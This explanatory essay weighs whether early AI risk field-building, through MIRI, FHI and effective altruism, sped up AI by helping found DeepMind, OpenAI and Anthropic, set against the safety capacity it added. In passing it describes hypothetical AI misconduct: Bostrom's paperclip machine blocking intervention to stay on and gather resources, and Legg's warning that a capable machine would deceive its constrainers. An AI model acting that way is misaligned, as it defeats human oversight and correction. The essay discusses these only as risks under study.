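# Did early AI risk field-building do more good than harm? Weighing faster AI against added safety capacity

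## What does a verdict on early AI risk field-building weigh?

Early AI risk field-building was the effort by a small group of writers, researchers and donors, between about 2000 and 2020, to spread the concern that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic and to bring people, money and institutions to the problem. Some of the people they reached became safety researchers or policy advisers, while others founded, funded or joined the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. So even people who share the concern disagree about whether the work did more good than harm.

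Sandberg (2024) describes field-building in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute where he worked. In his account, field-builders persuade other practitioners that a new topic deserves study, show that progress on it is possible, draw up research agendas and set up organisations. If all goes well, they also steer money and interest towards the field.

### The early field, 2000 to 2020

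Worry about advanced AI is older than the field. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build such a machine safely. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), the institute later stopped trying to create advanced AI or speed its arrival and turned to the dangers, though the date of the change is unclear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a main subject only from about 2011.

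Both men feared a system far more capable than people that pursues a badly chosen goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who tries to intervene, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to do both.

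Much of the early activity was writing and talk. In November 2006 the Oxford institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, grew out of it, and its core texts were a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute held a yearly public conference from 2006 to 2012. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it then sold the conference and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden cautiously suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

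The money came late. For its first few years the Oxford institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Donors and recruits then came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that began in Oxford in 2011, pointed graduates towards work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute's staff reached about 40 before the pandemic. The investor Jaan Tallinn also began to fund grants through the new Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

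Sandberg warns that his account is biased and incomplete, and adds that others did most of the field-building on many of the institute's topics. The early field was a loose network without a common plan, and its members often wanted different things.

### Time lost, capacity gained

A verdict weighs how much early field-building accelerated AI against how much safety capacity it added. A timeline is the time left until AI is powerful enough to transform society or threaten it, and acceleration is the amount by which an action shortens that timeline, in days, months or years. Warnings about a very powerful technology also advertise it, and they may have led founders and investors to build AI sooner than they otherwise would have. Recruits who came for the safety work may have ended up making models more capable, and some safety research may have been commercially useful. The effect runs mostly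 through frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day.

The benefit to weigh against faster AI is safety capacity, meaning the people, teams, ideas, money and policy attention available to reduce the risk. It grows when a researcher who would have gone into finance studies how AI systems deceive their users instead, or when a concept saves later researchers a year of confusion. *Lessons for building up a cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats early texts such as *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays as a knowledge base, a stock of common ideas for newcomers who knew little about the subject. Policy attention is harder to count, but it includes the governance programme that the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up at the Oxford institute in 2017, which became the institute's largest team.

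A single act can both speed up AI and add safety capacity. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier lab Anthropic, concedes this about his own company. He argues that a leading lab can pull its rivals more strongly towards better safety practice, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which he calls a real tension (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He judges that Anthropic has handled this tension well, though he is an interested party. His description of it is still useful because it rules out reaching a verdict by sorting people or organisations into helpful and harmful groups and comparing the size of each.

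Whether faster AI counts as a harm depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Powerful AI may also cure diseases, and if it does, each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will count acceleration as a benefit. Most people who argue over the early field take the danger seriously, and they value time because safety research, regulation and public understanding all require it.

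Some years are also worth more than others. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve). Suppose he is right and the early field made every model arrive a year sooner. The world would then have lost a year near the beginning, when there was less to study, and would still go through the later, more instructive stages at the original speed. That is a smaller loss than a year at the end, but still a loss, because governments and universities would have had that year too.

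### Why a good result does not settle the matter

Defenders of the early field can point to real achievements, and critics to real companies. An everyday case shows why neither is enough.

About 100 people swim in a flooded quarry outside a town each summer, and two of them drown. A residents' group puts up posters about the danger, gets the quarry into the local paper and raises money for lifeguards. The publicity makes the quarry famous, and 400 people swim there the next summer. Eight get into trouble. The lifeguards rescue five of them, and three drown. The group can truthfully say that its lifeguards saved five people, but three people died, one more than would have died without the campaign.

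Now suppose that a travel website was about to feature the quarry anyway, and that the same 400 swimmers would have come without the posters. With no lifeguards, all eight would have drowned, so the campaign saved five lives. The posters, rescues and deaths are the same in both stories, but the verdict changes from one life lost to five lives saved because what would have happened without the campaign is different.

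An action's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For the early field, the action is all the work done up to about 2020, and the comparison is a world in which nobody did it. The impact of a single organisation, such as MIRI, is a narrower question, because others might have done its work if it hadn't existed.

Harm and benefit need to be measured against the same comparison world, and it is easy to switch worlds by mistake. In the first version of the quarry example, the posters drew the crowd. A critic might blame the group for the six extra people who got into trouble, then dismiss the rescues because the town would have hired lifeguards for such a crowd anyway. He would count six extra deaths when there was one, because he measures the harm against a world without a crowd and the benefit against a world with one. A defender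 who counts all five rescues as lives saved overstates the benefit, because most of those five swimmers would have stayed at home without the posters.

People can make the same mistake when arguing about AI. If early advocates brought today's models forward by three years, a defender cannot credit their safety teams with every accident they prevented in those models, because without the advocates the models would not exist yet. If the models would have arrived on the same date anyway, a critic cannot blame the advocates for speeding up AI, and a defender can credit the safety teams with every accident they prevented, except those that other people's safety work would have prevented by then.

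Let P₁ be the probability of an AI catastrophe in the actual world and P₀ the probability in a comparison world without the early field. The field's net reduction in risk is P₀ − P₁, which is positive if the work made the world safer. Acceleration and safety capacity both affect P₁, so neither is enough for a verdict on its own. The main difficulty is estimating P₀, since nobody can observe it.

A fair comparison of the world with the early field and the world without it looks at how prepared each is when powerful AI arrives there, even if the dates differ. Comparing both worlds in 2026 would show few safety researchers in the world without the field. But if powerful AI arrives later in that world, people there have more years to prepare, and some presumably would. Accounting for this helps the critics if concern about AI would have grown on its own as the systems improved, but very little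 if it needed early writers to get started.

It is doubtful how much we can learn from the historical record about what would have happened without early AI risk field-building. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, outlines how the early organisations shaped later ones but does not classify those effects as good or bad, noting that it is "very difficult to properly allocate counterfactual credit". That caution is sensible, but some guesses are better supported than others, because there is evidence about parts of the alternative history, such as whether other companies were already pursuing the same techniques.

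### Effect, decision and present value

Arguments about the early field often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether early field-building made the world safer or more dangerous. Asking whether it did more good than harm is asking about these past effects, so the answer can use hindsight.

Another question is whether the people involved made reasonable decisions given what they could know at the time. The deep learning methods behind today's systems took off in 2012. By then Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing for a decade, and much of their work was about idealised agents that calculate the best way to reach a goal. Someone who published a warning in 2005 could hardly have foreseen which companies its readers would start. Careful choices can turn out badly and careless ones well, so a finding of net harm or net benefit would not show whether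 anyone had been reckless.

Any harm from early field-building has little bearing on whether such work is worth doing now, because most of that harm can't be undone. If field-building in 2015 brought powerful AI a year closer, closing a safety team today would not restore that year. Safety work can therefore be worth funding even if the early publicity was a mistake. The history still matters in one way, because whatever led safety recruits to build more powerful AI in the past may still be doing so.

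The word "mistake" tends to obscure these distinctions. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether their community had made any big mistakes. The more common answers included that it had supported the leading AI companies, leading to a race between them, and that it had neglected policy, but there was no consensus. The sample was small, everyone in it accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and nobody from MIRI took part. Calling support for the companies a mistake might mean that it did damage, that people should have known better at the time, or that they should stop now. Evidence for one of these claims is at best weak evidence for the others.

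The effect of early field-building has become a more pressing question in 2026 because the heads of labs with ties to that history have begun to treat speed as a danger. Amodei called for slower progress in September. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and, with reservations about the details, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had presented at the Oxford institute's first AI conference in January 2011. By the end of November, Altman was also asking for limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

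## How do critics argue that the early field did net harm?

Critics have mostly made their case in short pieces: a passage in a forum post, a magazine essay, a blog, and a few comments under a funder's article. These differ in tone and target, but together they support an argument with three premises.

1. The early field helped to cause the frontier labs.
2. The labs brought powerful AI closer.
3. The lost time was worth more than the safety capacity gained.

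If all three premises are true relative to the same comparison world, the field made an AI catastrophe more likely. Critics can use investment records and old forum posts to show that the field helped start a company. To show that the company made AI arrive sooner, they have to say who else would have built the same systems, and when. To support the third premise, they have to estimate the danger and what people would have done with the extra years. Critics have offered the most evidence for the link between the field and the labs, and the least for the claim that the loss outweighed the gain.

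"Helped to cause" also doesn't specify how much the field contributed. Suppose the early field persuaded a group to found a lab in 2010 that they would otherwise have founded in 2013. A critic can then blame the field only for the lab starting three years earlier.

### The link between the field and the labs

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that ideas about AI alignment, together with the effective altruism community and the rationality community that grew up around LessWrong, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They said they would feel better if none of the three existed, and they thought their circle had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". They also said they felt quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality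 community*.

The passage is testimony and does not document the three foundings or give the size of the effect on timelines. But it was written by members of the network it criticises, who had reason to think well of that network, so it is some evidence of who influenced whom. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because knowing the early advocates well would not tell the writers what Google would have done without them.

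The suspicion predates their post. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy relayed the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Berger said he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

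By then Yudkowsky had reached a much harsher judgement of OpenAI. He said that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. He said this while arguing about how much social status billionaires deserve, and Elon Musk was one of OpenAI's founders. A reader commenting on the researcher Richard Ngo's post *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* recalls Yudkowsky saying in an interview that he "did my crying in 2015". The reader takes this to mean that OpenAI's founding that year convinced Yudkowsky that superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to align it.

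Yudkowsky blamed the people who launched OpenAI and did not mention the early field in his statement. His criticism applies to the field only if the field's warnings led to the launch. In that case, some of the blame falls on Yudkowsky, whose writing helped inspire the company, according to OpenAI's chief executive.

In the June 2024 Salon essay *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, than the "doomers" who warn against it. Torres supports this claim by tracing connections between people and funding. Two of DeepMind's founders spoke at the Singularity Institute's yearly conference in 2010, and one of them used the occasion to approach an investor. Jaan Tallinn, who calls AGI by far the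 biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Shane Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind.

Those facts are good evidence that the early field helped bring about the labs. Torres concludes from them that DeepMind might not have got started without the conference, "or at least not when it did", which may mean a delay of only months. Torres also makes the much larger claim that there would probably be no AGI race at all without the doomers. To support that claim, Torres would have to show that nobody outside the network was likely to start a race, but the essay includes little about anyone outside it.

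Anthropic is a more indirect case than the other two labs. Its founders left OpenAI and started it in 2021, after the early period had ended, so early field-building can only have caused it through people already recruited and donors already convinced. That still counts as an effect, but each extra step is another point where events might have gone the same way without the early field.

### Did the labs bring AI closer?

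The most detailed criticism concerns what safety-minded people did once they were inside AI companies. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger henryaj, who joined effective altruism in about 2013, compares people who feared AI with virologists who were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, but whose experiments on making them more dangerous may have started a pandemic. The essay says safety-minded people sped up AI by helping to develop training on human feedback, which turned raw language models into usable assistants, and by helping to discover scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger. Before anyone knew these laws, the blogger argues, a company had little reason to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model.

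The essay's best evidence is a story from the journalist Karen Hao. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips to OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wanted to use all of the chips for one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. The episode shows that Amodei, who had ties to the early field, argued against a slower option that some of his colleagues favoured. It does not show that a rival company would also have waited, and henryaj concedes that "the counterfactual is unknown".

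The blogger uses the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build the bomb only when he believed that Germany was building one. With language models, the blogger argues, it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training or wanted to, so silence was the better course. Whether a serious rival existed is the right question, but the blogger doesn't investigate what other companies were planning. The blogger also suggests that the American effort to stay ahead of China may have provoked the competition it was meant to prevent, and cites a Chinese open model that nearly matches one of Anthropic's best. But a strong Chinese model in 2026 is also what one would expect if Chinese companies had been determined to compete all along.

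Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that researchers who had joined the companies to work on alignment did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work whose main effect is to make AI more powerful) lost most of its meaning. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined it, partly because they thought a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He considers ChatGPT's launch one of the events that most sped up AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the industry.

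Ngo responds to the usual defence, that someone else would have done the work anyway, by arguing that the likeliest "someone else" was often another researcher who also claimed to be working for safety and justified the work in the same way. The defence may therefore hold for each person but not for the group. Suppose two safety-minded teams were each ready to build a product and no one else was close. Either team could truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing, yet the product would not have appeared if both had held back. Because a verdict on the whole early field concerns the group, a defender has to identify people whom the field did not influence and show that they were about as close to doing the same work.

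In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one of the three, apparently Tallinn, makes the same defence, rejecting the suggestion that AI would have arrived much later if he had not invested. He writes that well-known founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories ordinary venture capital would have funded Anthropic from the start. His policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, which he thinks is most needed if AI moves fast. But he accepts that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. This is close to Ngo's point about groups, but it weakens the investor's defence less, because there were many venture capitalists and most of them had never worried about AI.

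None of these critics estimates the acceleration in months or years. They show that people from the early field were present, and sometimes decisive, when the companies chose to go faster. Estimating the time lost would require comparing the labs with the rest of the industry.

### Was the lost time worth more than the gain?

Even a large acceleration could be worth accepting if the safety capacity that came with it was valuable enough. Remmelt Ellen argues that an important part of that capacity is worth less than nothing. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he claims that a technical safety researcher who takes a job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic can expect to do harm. His reasons include these:

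- Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so researchers looking for a general way to contain them can't catch up.
- Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies to turn them into products.
- A researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it.
- Competition pushes the labs away from their original aims.

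Ellen is writing about jobs at the labs rather than early field-building, but his argument affects how both should be judged. Defenders count the labs' safety teams among the early field's achievements. If Ellen is right, those teams should be counted among its harms, along with whatever the field did to supply them with recruits. However, he describes how harm could happen without showing how often it does. His reasons, if accepted in full, also seem to imply that the public would be safer if the labs stopped doing safety research altogether. His argument depends mostly on his claim that catching up is hopeless. A reader who thinks that safety researchers can make progress will probably consider their work worthwhile despite its commercial side effects.

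Another reply to the critics is that slower progress would not have been safer. The main argument is that a delay creates an overhang, which is unused potential for progress that builds up and is later released quickly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Ngo quotes, argued that if people held back from scaling up models, others would later scale them faster from a lower starting point. He preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because companies already spending that much can't increase their spending as suddenly. If he is right, some of the time lost before 2020 was regained later, because the approach to dangerous systems became slower and more manageable.

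Ngo objects to how his colleagues used the idea of overhangs. Each of them sped up the ingredient of progress they worked on, such as algorithms or investment, and assumed that some other ingredient would eventually limit the pace. If people who care about safety push on every ingredient, nothing is left to hold progress back. The last candidate was the supply of computer chips, but Ngo doubts that it still limits progress now that AI has redirected so much of the world's capital. He cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of real growth in American output in the first nine months of 2025. His objection is strong against overhangs as a general excuse for speed, but weaker against Christiano's narrower claim, because heavy spending now could still leave less room for a sudden jump later.

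Ngo still does not conclude that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He says that would require large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he can't do reliably. But he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. This judgement about trust could be correct even if the early field did more good than harm.

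The table shows what each critic contributes to the three premises.

| Critic | The field helped to cause the labs | The labs brought AI closer | The loss outweighed the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka and Pace | Insider testimony | Assertion, with no size given | Tentative preference for a world without the labs |
| Yudkowsky, on OpenAI | No claim | Assumption | Assertion |
| Torres | Evidence about people and money | Inference from that evidence | No weighing of benefits |
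| henryaj | Examples of recruits in key roles | Some evidence, with the alternative history left open | Suggestion only |
| Ellen | No claim | Possible mechanisms, without measurements | Argument that safety work at the labs does harm |
| Ngo | Examples of alignment researchers' influence inside the labs | Evidence, partly from his own time at OpenAI | No verdict |

No one in the table supports all three premises with evidence. A critic could legitimately try to build the full argument by combining Torres's history of the foundings, henryaj's story of the supercomputer and Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, but none of the three has made that argument.

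### Critics who disagree about the danger

The critics also disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. Yudkowsky and Ellen think it does, and that the people who understood this best made matters worse. They consider every lost year a serious harm.

Torres agrees that the race poses many dangers but is sceptical of predictions of extinction, and says the greatest underlying danger is the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Torres compares their members to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain, and urges governments to stop listening to them. This is mainly a charge of hypocrisy and power-seeking, which can be true even if no catastrophe was ever likely, so it does little to show that the early field raised the risk of one.

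Cowen accepts much of the history but regrets little of it. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that he would give Habryka and Pace's remarks "a different valence", praised the movements for their remarkable influence, and called the doomsters "de facto the greatest accelerationists". He also argued that because the US national security establishment is responsible for threats to the country's survival, more talk of doom gives security officials more control over AI, which he expected to disappoint the people doing the talking. Some insiders now share the worry. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists four current strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes, including trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously.

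These critics therefore roughly agree that the early field helped create the labs, but not that it did net harm. Torres and Cowen's support for the first point is useful evidence because neither shares Yudkowsky's fears. But citing them for the claim that lost time made a catastrophe more likely relies on a premise that neither defends.

### The exchange of March 2026

Supporters and critics of the field answered each other directly in March 2026. Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on capacity-building, which means bringing more talented people into work on catastrophic risks. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argued that capacity-building had been extremely valuable, and that many people about to join safety research or policy organisations would do more good by recruiting and training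 others.

Her appendix briefly covers possible harms. Capacity-builders might misrepresent key ideas to the public, put off people who would otherwise be sympathetic, or give influence to people who go on to do damage. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder who had been a large donor, but says her best guess is still "very positive on net". She does not list faster AI among the harms, though she says she has heard other arguments for a negative verdict and mostly left them out.

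One commenter argued that capacity-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date" if the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are loosely counted as results of it. The commenter added that it wasn't clear they should be counted, and gave no estimate of how much the labs sped up AI or what the recruits achieved.

Habryka, who had helped to publish the 2023 criticism, now partly defended the field. He found it "pretty plausible", but not obvious, that capacity-building had been strongly net negative even counting the labs. He said that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. These include a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and a community that is one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm done by the labs' acceleration.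 This is compatible with his earlier regret, since he can wish that the labs did not exist and still doubt that the field as a whole did net harm.

Bergal said her reasons were close to Habryka's, and went further. She did not believe the acceleration had been large enough for a slower world to gain much time for useful improvements. Without the movement, she thought, people would face the same risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". She presumably means less time in which people know what they are preparing for, since five years of warning may be more useful than eight years in which hardly anyone sees the problem. She added that so much money and interest now flows into AI for unrelated reasons that further capacity-building can speed it up far less than early work may have done.

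Bergal described part of her view as an intuition, and she offered no more figures than the commenter had. She also funds the kind of work in question, and Habryka's organisation is part of the field. Their replies still show where the disagreement lies. Bergal thinks that the acceleration was small and that awareness would have been scarce without the field. A critic who agrees with her that everything should be counted, but disagrees with either of these claims, would reach the opposite verdict.

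Habryka mainly objected to averaging over capacity-building, because he thinks some of it predictably does a great deal of good and some predictably does a great deal of harm. When another commenter asked which was which, he offered a rough test. Harmful programmes mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful personally, while good ones put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The test works better for a training programme than for much of the early field. For example, Yudkowsky's essays helped many readers make sense of AI, and some of those readers went on to found or fund labs.

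Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter worried that programmes meant for safety also train people who go on to do capabilities research. A reply used invented numbers to argue that such programmes could still help. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one. Someone from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, then wrote that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. They guessed that such a programme would do as much good as harm even if it added only one safety researcher for every hundred capabilities researchers.

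Those figures are reassuring about MATS, if the guess is roughly right. They are much less informative about the years before 2020, because the critics object to what a handful of founders, donors and research leaders did. A headcount includes someone who starts a frontier lab as just one capabilities researcher, even though that person may go on to hire thousands.

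## What part did AI risk advocates play in founding DeepMind and OpenAI?

AI risk advocates gave DeepMind an introduction and some early money, and they gave OpenAI's founders part of their motive for starting it. This help matters to the verdict only if the founders would not have found it elsewhere at about the same time. The evidence is better for OpenAI because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its leaders made many of the founders' private emails public. Much of the DeepMind story comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, who gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews.

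### How DeepMind reached Peter Thiel

Hassabis did not need advocates to persuade him that AGI was worth building. According to an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book on tianpan.co (2026), he had run a games studio and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and by 2009 he was looking for allies who also thought AGI was achievable. That year he met Shane Legg, whose dissertation on machine superintelligence ended with a warning that a capable machine would deceive anyone who tried to constrain it. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in human rights policy and conflict resolution. Most computer scientists then regarded talk of AGI with scepticism or pity, which probably made it harder to raise money.

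The founders wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire PayPal co-founder who paid for the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article about the company's history. He gave a talk there on how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, but his real aim was to get one minute with Thiel. The blogger millicosm, retelling Mallaby's account in *Book Review*, writes that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced the pair to Thiel.

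Hassabis had learned that Thiel played chess when he was young. He used his minute to say that the game is inexhaustible because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have very different powers but neither is strictly better. Thiel was intrigued and agreed to a proper meeting, and within months he had invested £1.4 million.

The evidence that DeepMind reached Thiel through the conference is good. The evidence for Yudkowsky's introduction is weaker, because the detailed account comes from a single book. But even if it happened exactly as Mallaby tells it, Thiel's money did not depend on it. Someone willing to spend a year getting into a conference would probably have found another way to approach a well-known investor.

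Thiel's willingness to listen is harder to separate from the early field's influence. He had been funding a conference about superintelligence, so a company that aimed to build it may have sounded less absurd to him than to other investors. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby offers a different explanation, that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was so clearly a contrarian bet. By late 2012, according to the review, he thought the company was too expensive and too mainstream to put more money in. This suggests he had not invested mainly to keep AGI in careful hands, since an investor with that aim probably wouldn't have been put off by DeepMind becoming mainstream.

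Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in DeepMind than critics sometimes imply. In a forum exchange titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is apparently Tallinn corrects the title, saying that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

DeepMind was able to raise money from investors other than Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. It had taken in more than $50 million by the time Google bought it in early 2014, but its last round nearly failed, according to tianpan.co's summary. DeepMind wanted $65 million, with Founders Fund as the main investor, but the firm's partners withdrew from that role because DeepMind had no product and no plan for one. Suleyman then turned to Solina Chau, who invested on behalf of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. She had met Hassabis in 2012 and was interested in the science.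 Her firm put in $13.6 million and Founders Fund $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. By then, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more.

So DeepMind had several possible sources of money by 2013, including some with no connection to the early field. Thiel is the only large backer anyone names for 2010. If nobody else would have funded the company that year, its founders might have had to wait until about 2012, when neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images and large companies took notice. That suggests a delay of two or three years at most, and perhaps only a few months if another rich contrarian was available. A late start could also have let Google, which was already watching AI research closely in 2012, hire the same researchers first.

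Without the advocates, DeepMind would probably still have started, but later or with less money. Its aims might have been much the same, since Legg had worked out the danger in his own academic research and Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". When they sold to Google, Hassabis and Suleyman insisted on an independent ethics and safety board, a ban on military uses and control over their own research. Their demand for a safety board is some evidence that the founders cared about safety, but the board met only once, so the advocates can't claim much credit for it.

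### Why Musk and Altman wanted a rival to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released by the company and through the lawsuit.

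A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The new lab would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk agreed to all of it.

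Exhibits listed in the journalist Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* show how they developed the idea. In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk proposed calling the lab Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to rule everyone. He said that if he really believed AI might be "the biggest near-term existential threat", he ought to act on that belief.

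Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI was founded. In February 2016 he told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should spend whatever it took to hire the best people. By that December he was wondering whether the non-profit structure had been a mistake, because it had reduced the sense of urgency. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without immediate and dramatic action.

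In court in 2026, the founders gave similar reasons. Musk testified that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI, and that he wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google, as Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. Altman testified that he and the other founders believed no one person should control AGI. He also said he had almost decided against starting OpenAI because Google was so far ahead, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

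Both men had something to gain from their testimony. Musk wanted the jury to believe that he had funded a charity that others then stole, while OpenAI's lawyers said he had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he couldn't control it. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The 2015 emails are better evidence because they predate the lawsuit. But Altman was seeking help from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger.

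OpenAI's founders feared both that AI could be catastrophic, which was the early field's main message, and that Google would own it, which any competitor might have worried about without having heard of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But a purely commercial rival would not usually begin by asking whether anyone could stop the technology. Altman testified that Google's lead nearly put him off, and an ordinary business calculation might have stopped him, so it seems likely that fear of the danger helped him decide to go ahead.

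### The influence of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out the year before Altman's email. Musk and Altman had both reportedly read it and are thought to have met Bostrom in 2015. The timing makes it plausible that the book influenced them, but Altman mentioned neither Bostrom nor the book in his May pitch or his June plan.

Musk's worry may also predate *Superintelligence*. In tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby, Musk and Page were already arguing at a Napa Valley party in autumn 2013 about whether machines should succeed humanity. If that date is right, the book could have strengthened Musk's fear or given him better arguments for it, but it can't have started it.

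Hassabis and Musk reacted in opposite ways to the idea of a single dominant AI project, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". Hassabis thought that one careful team, working in seclusion, offered the best chance of safe AI. Musk feared a single project because he didn't trust the people who would be in charge, so he wanted to spread AI development out. The early field's ideas therefore didn't dictate either founder's plan, but they did make it seem extremely important who built AGI first, and that may have been enough to create a race.

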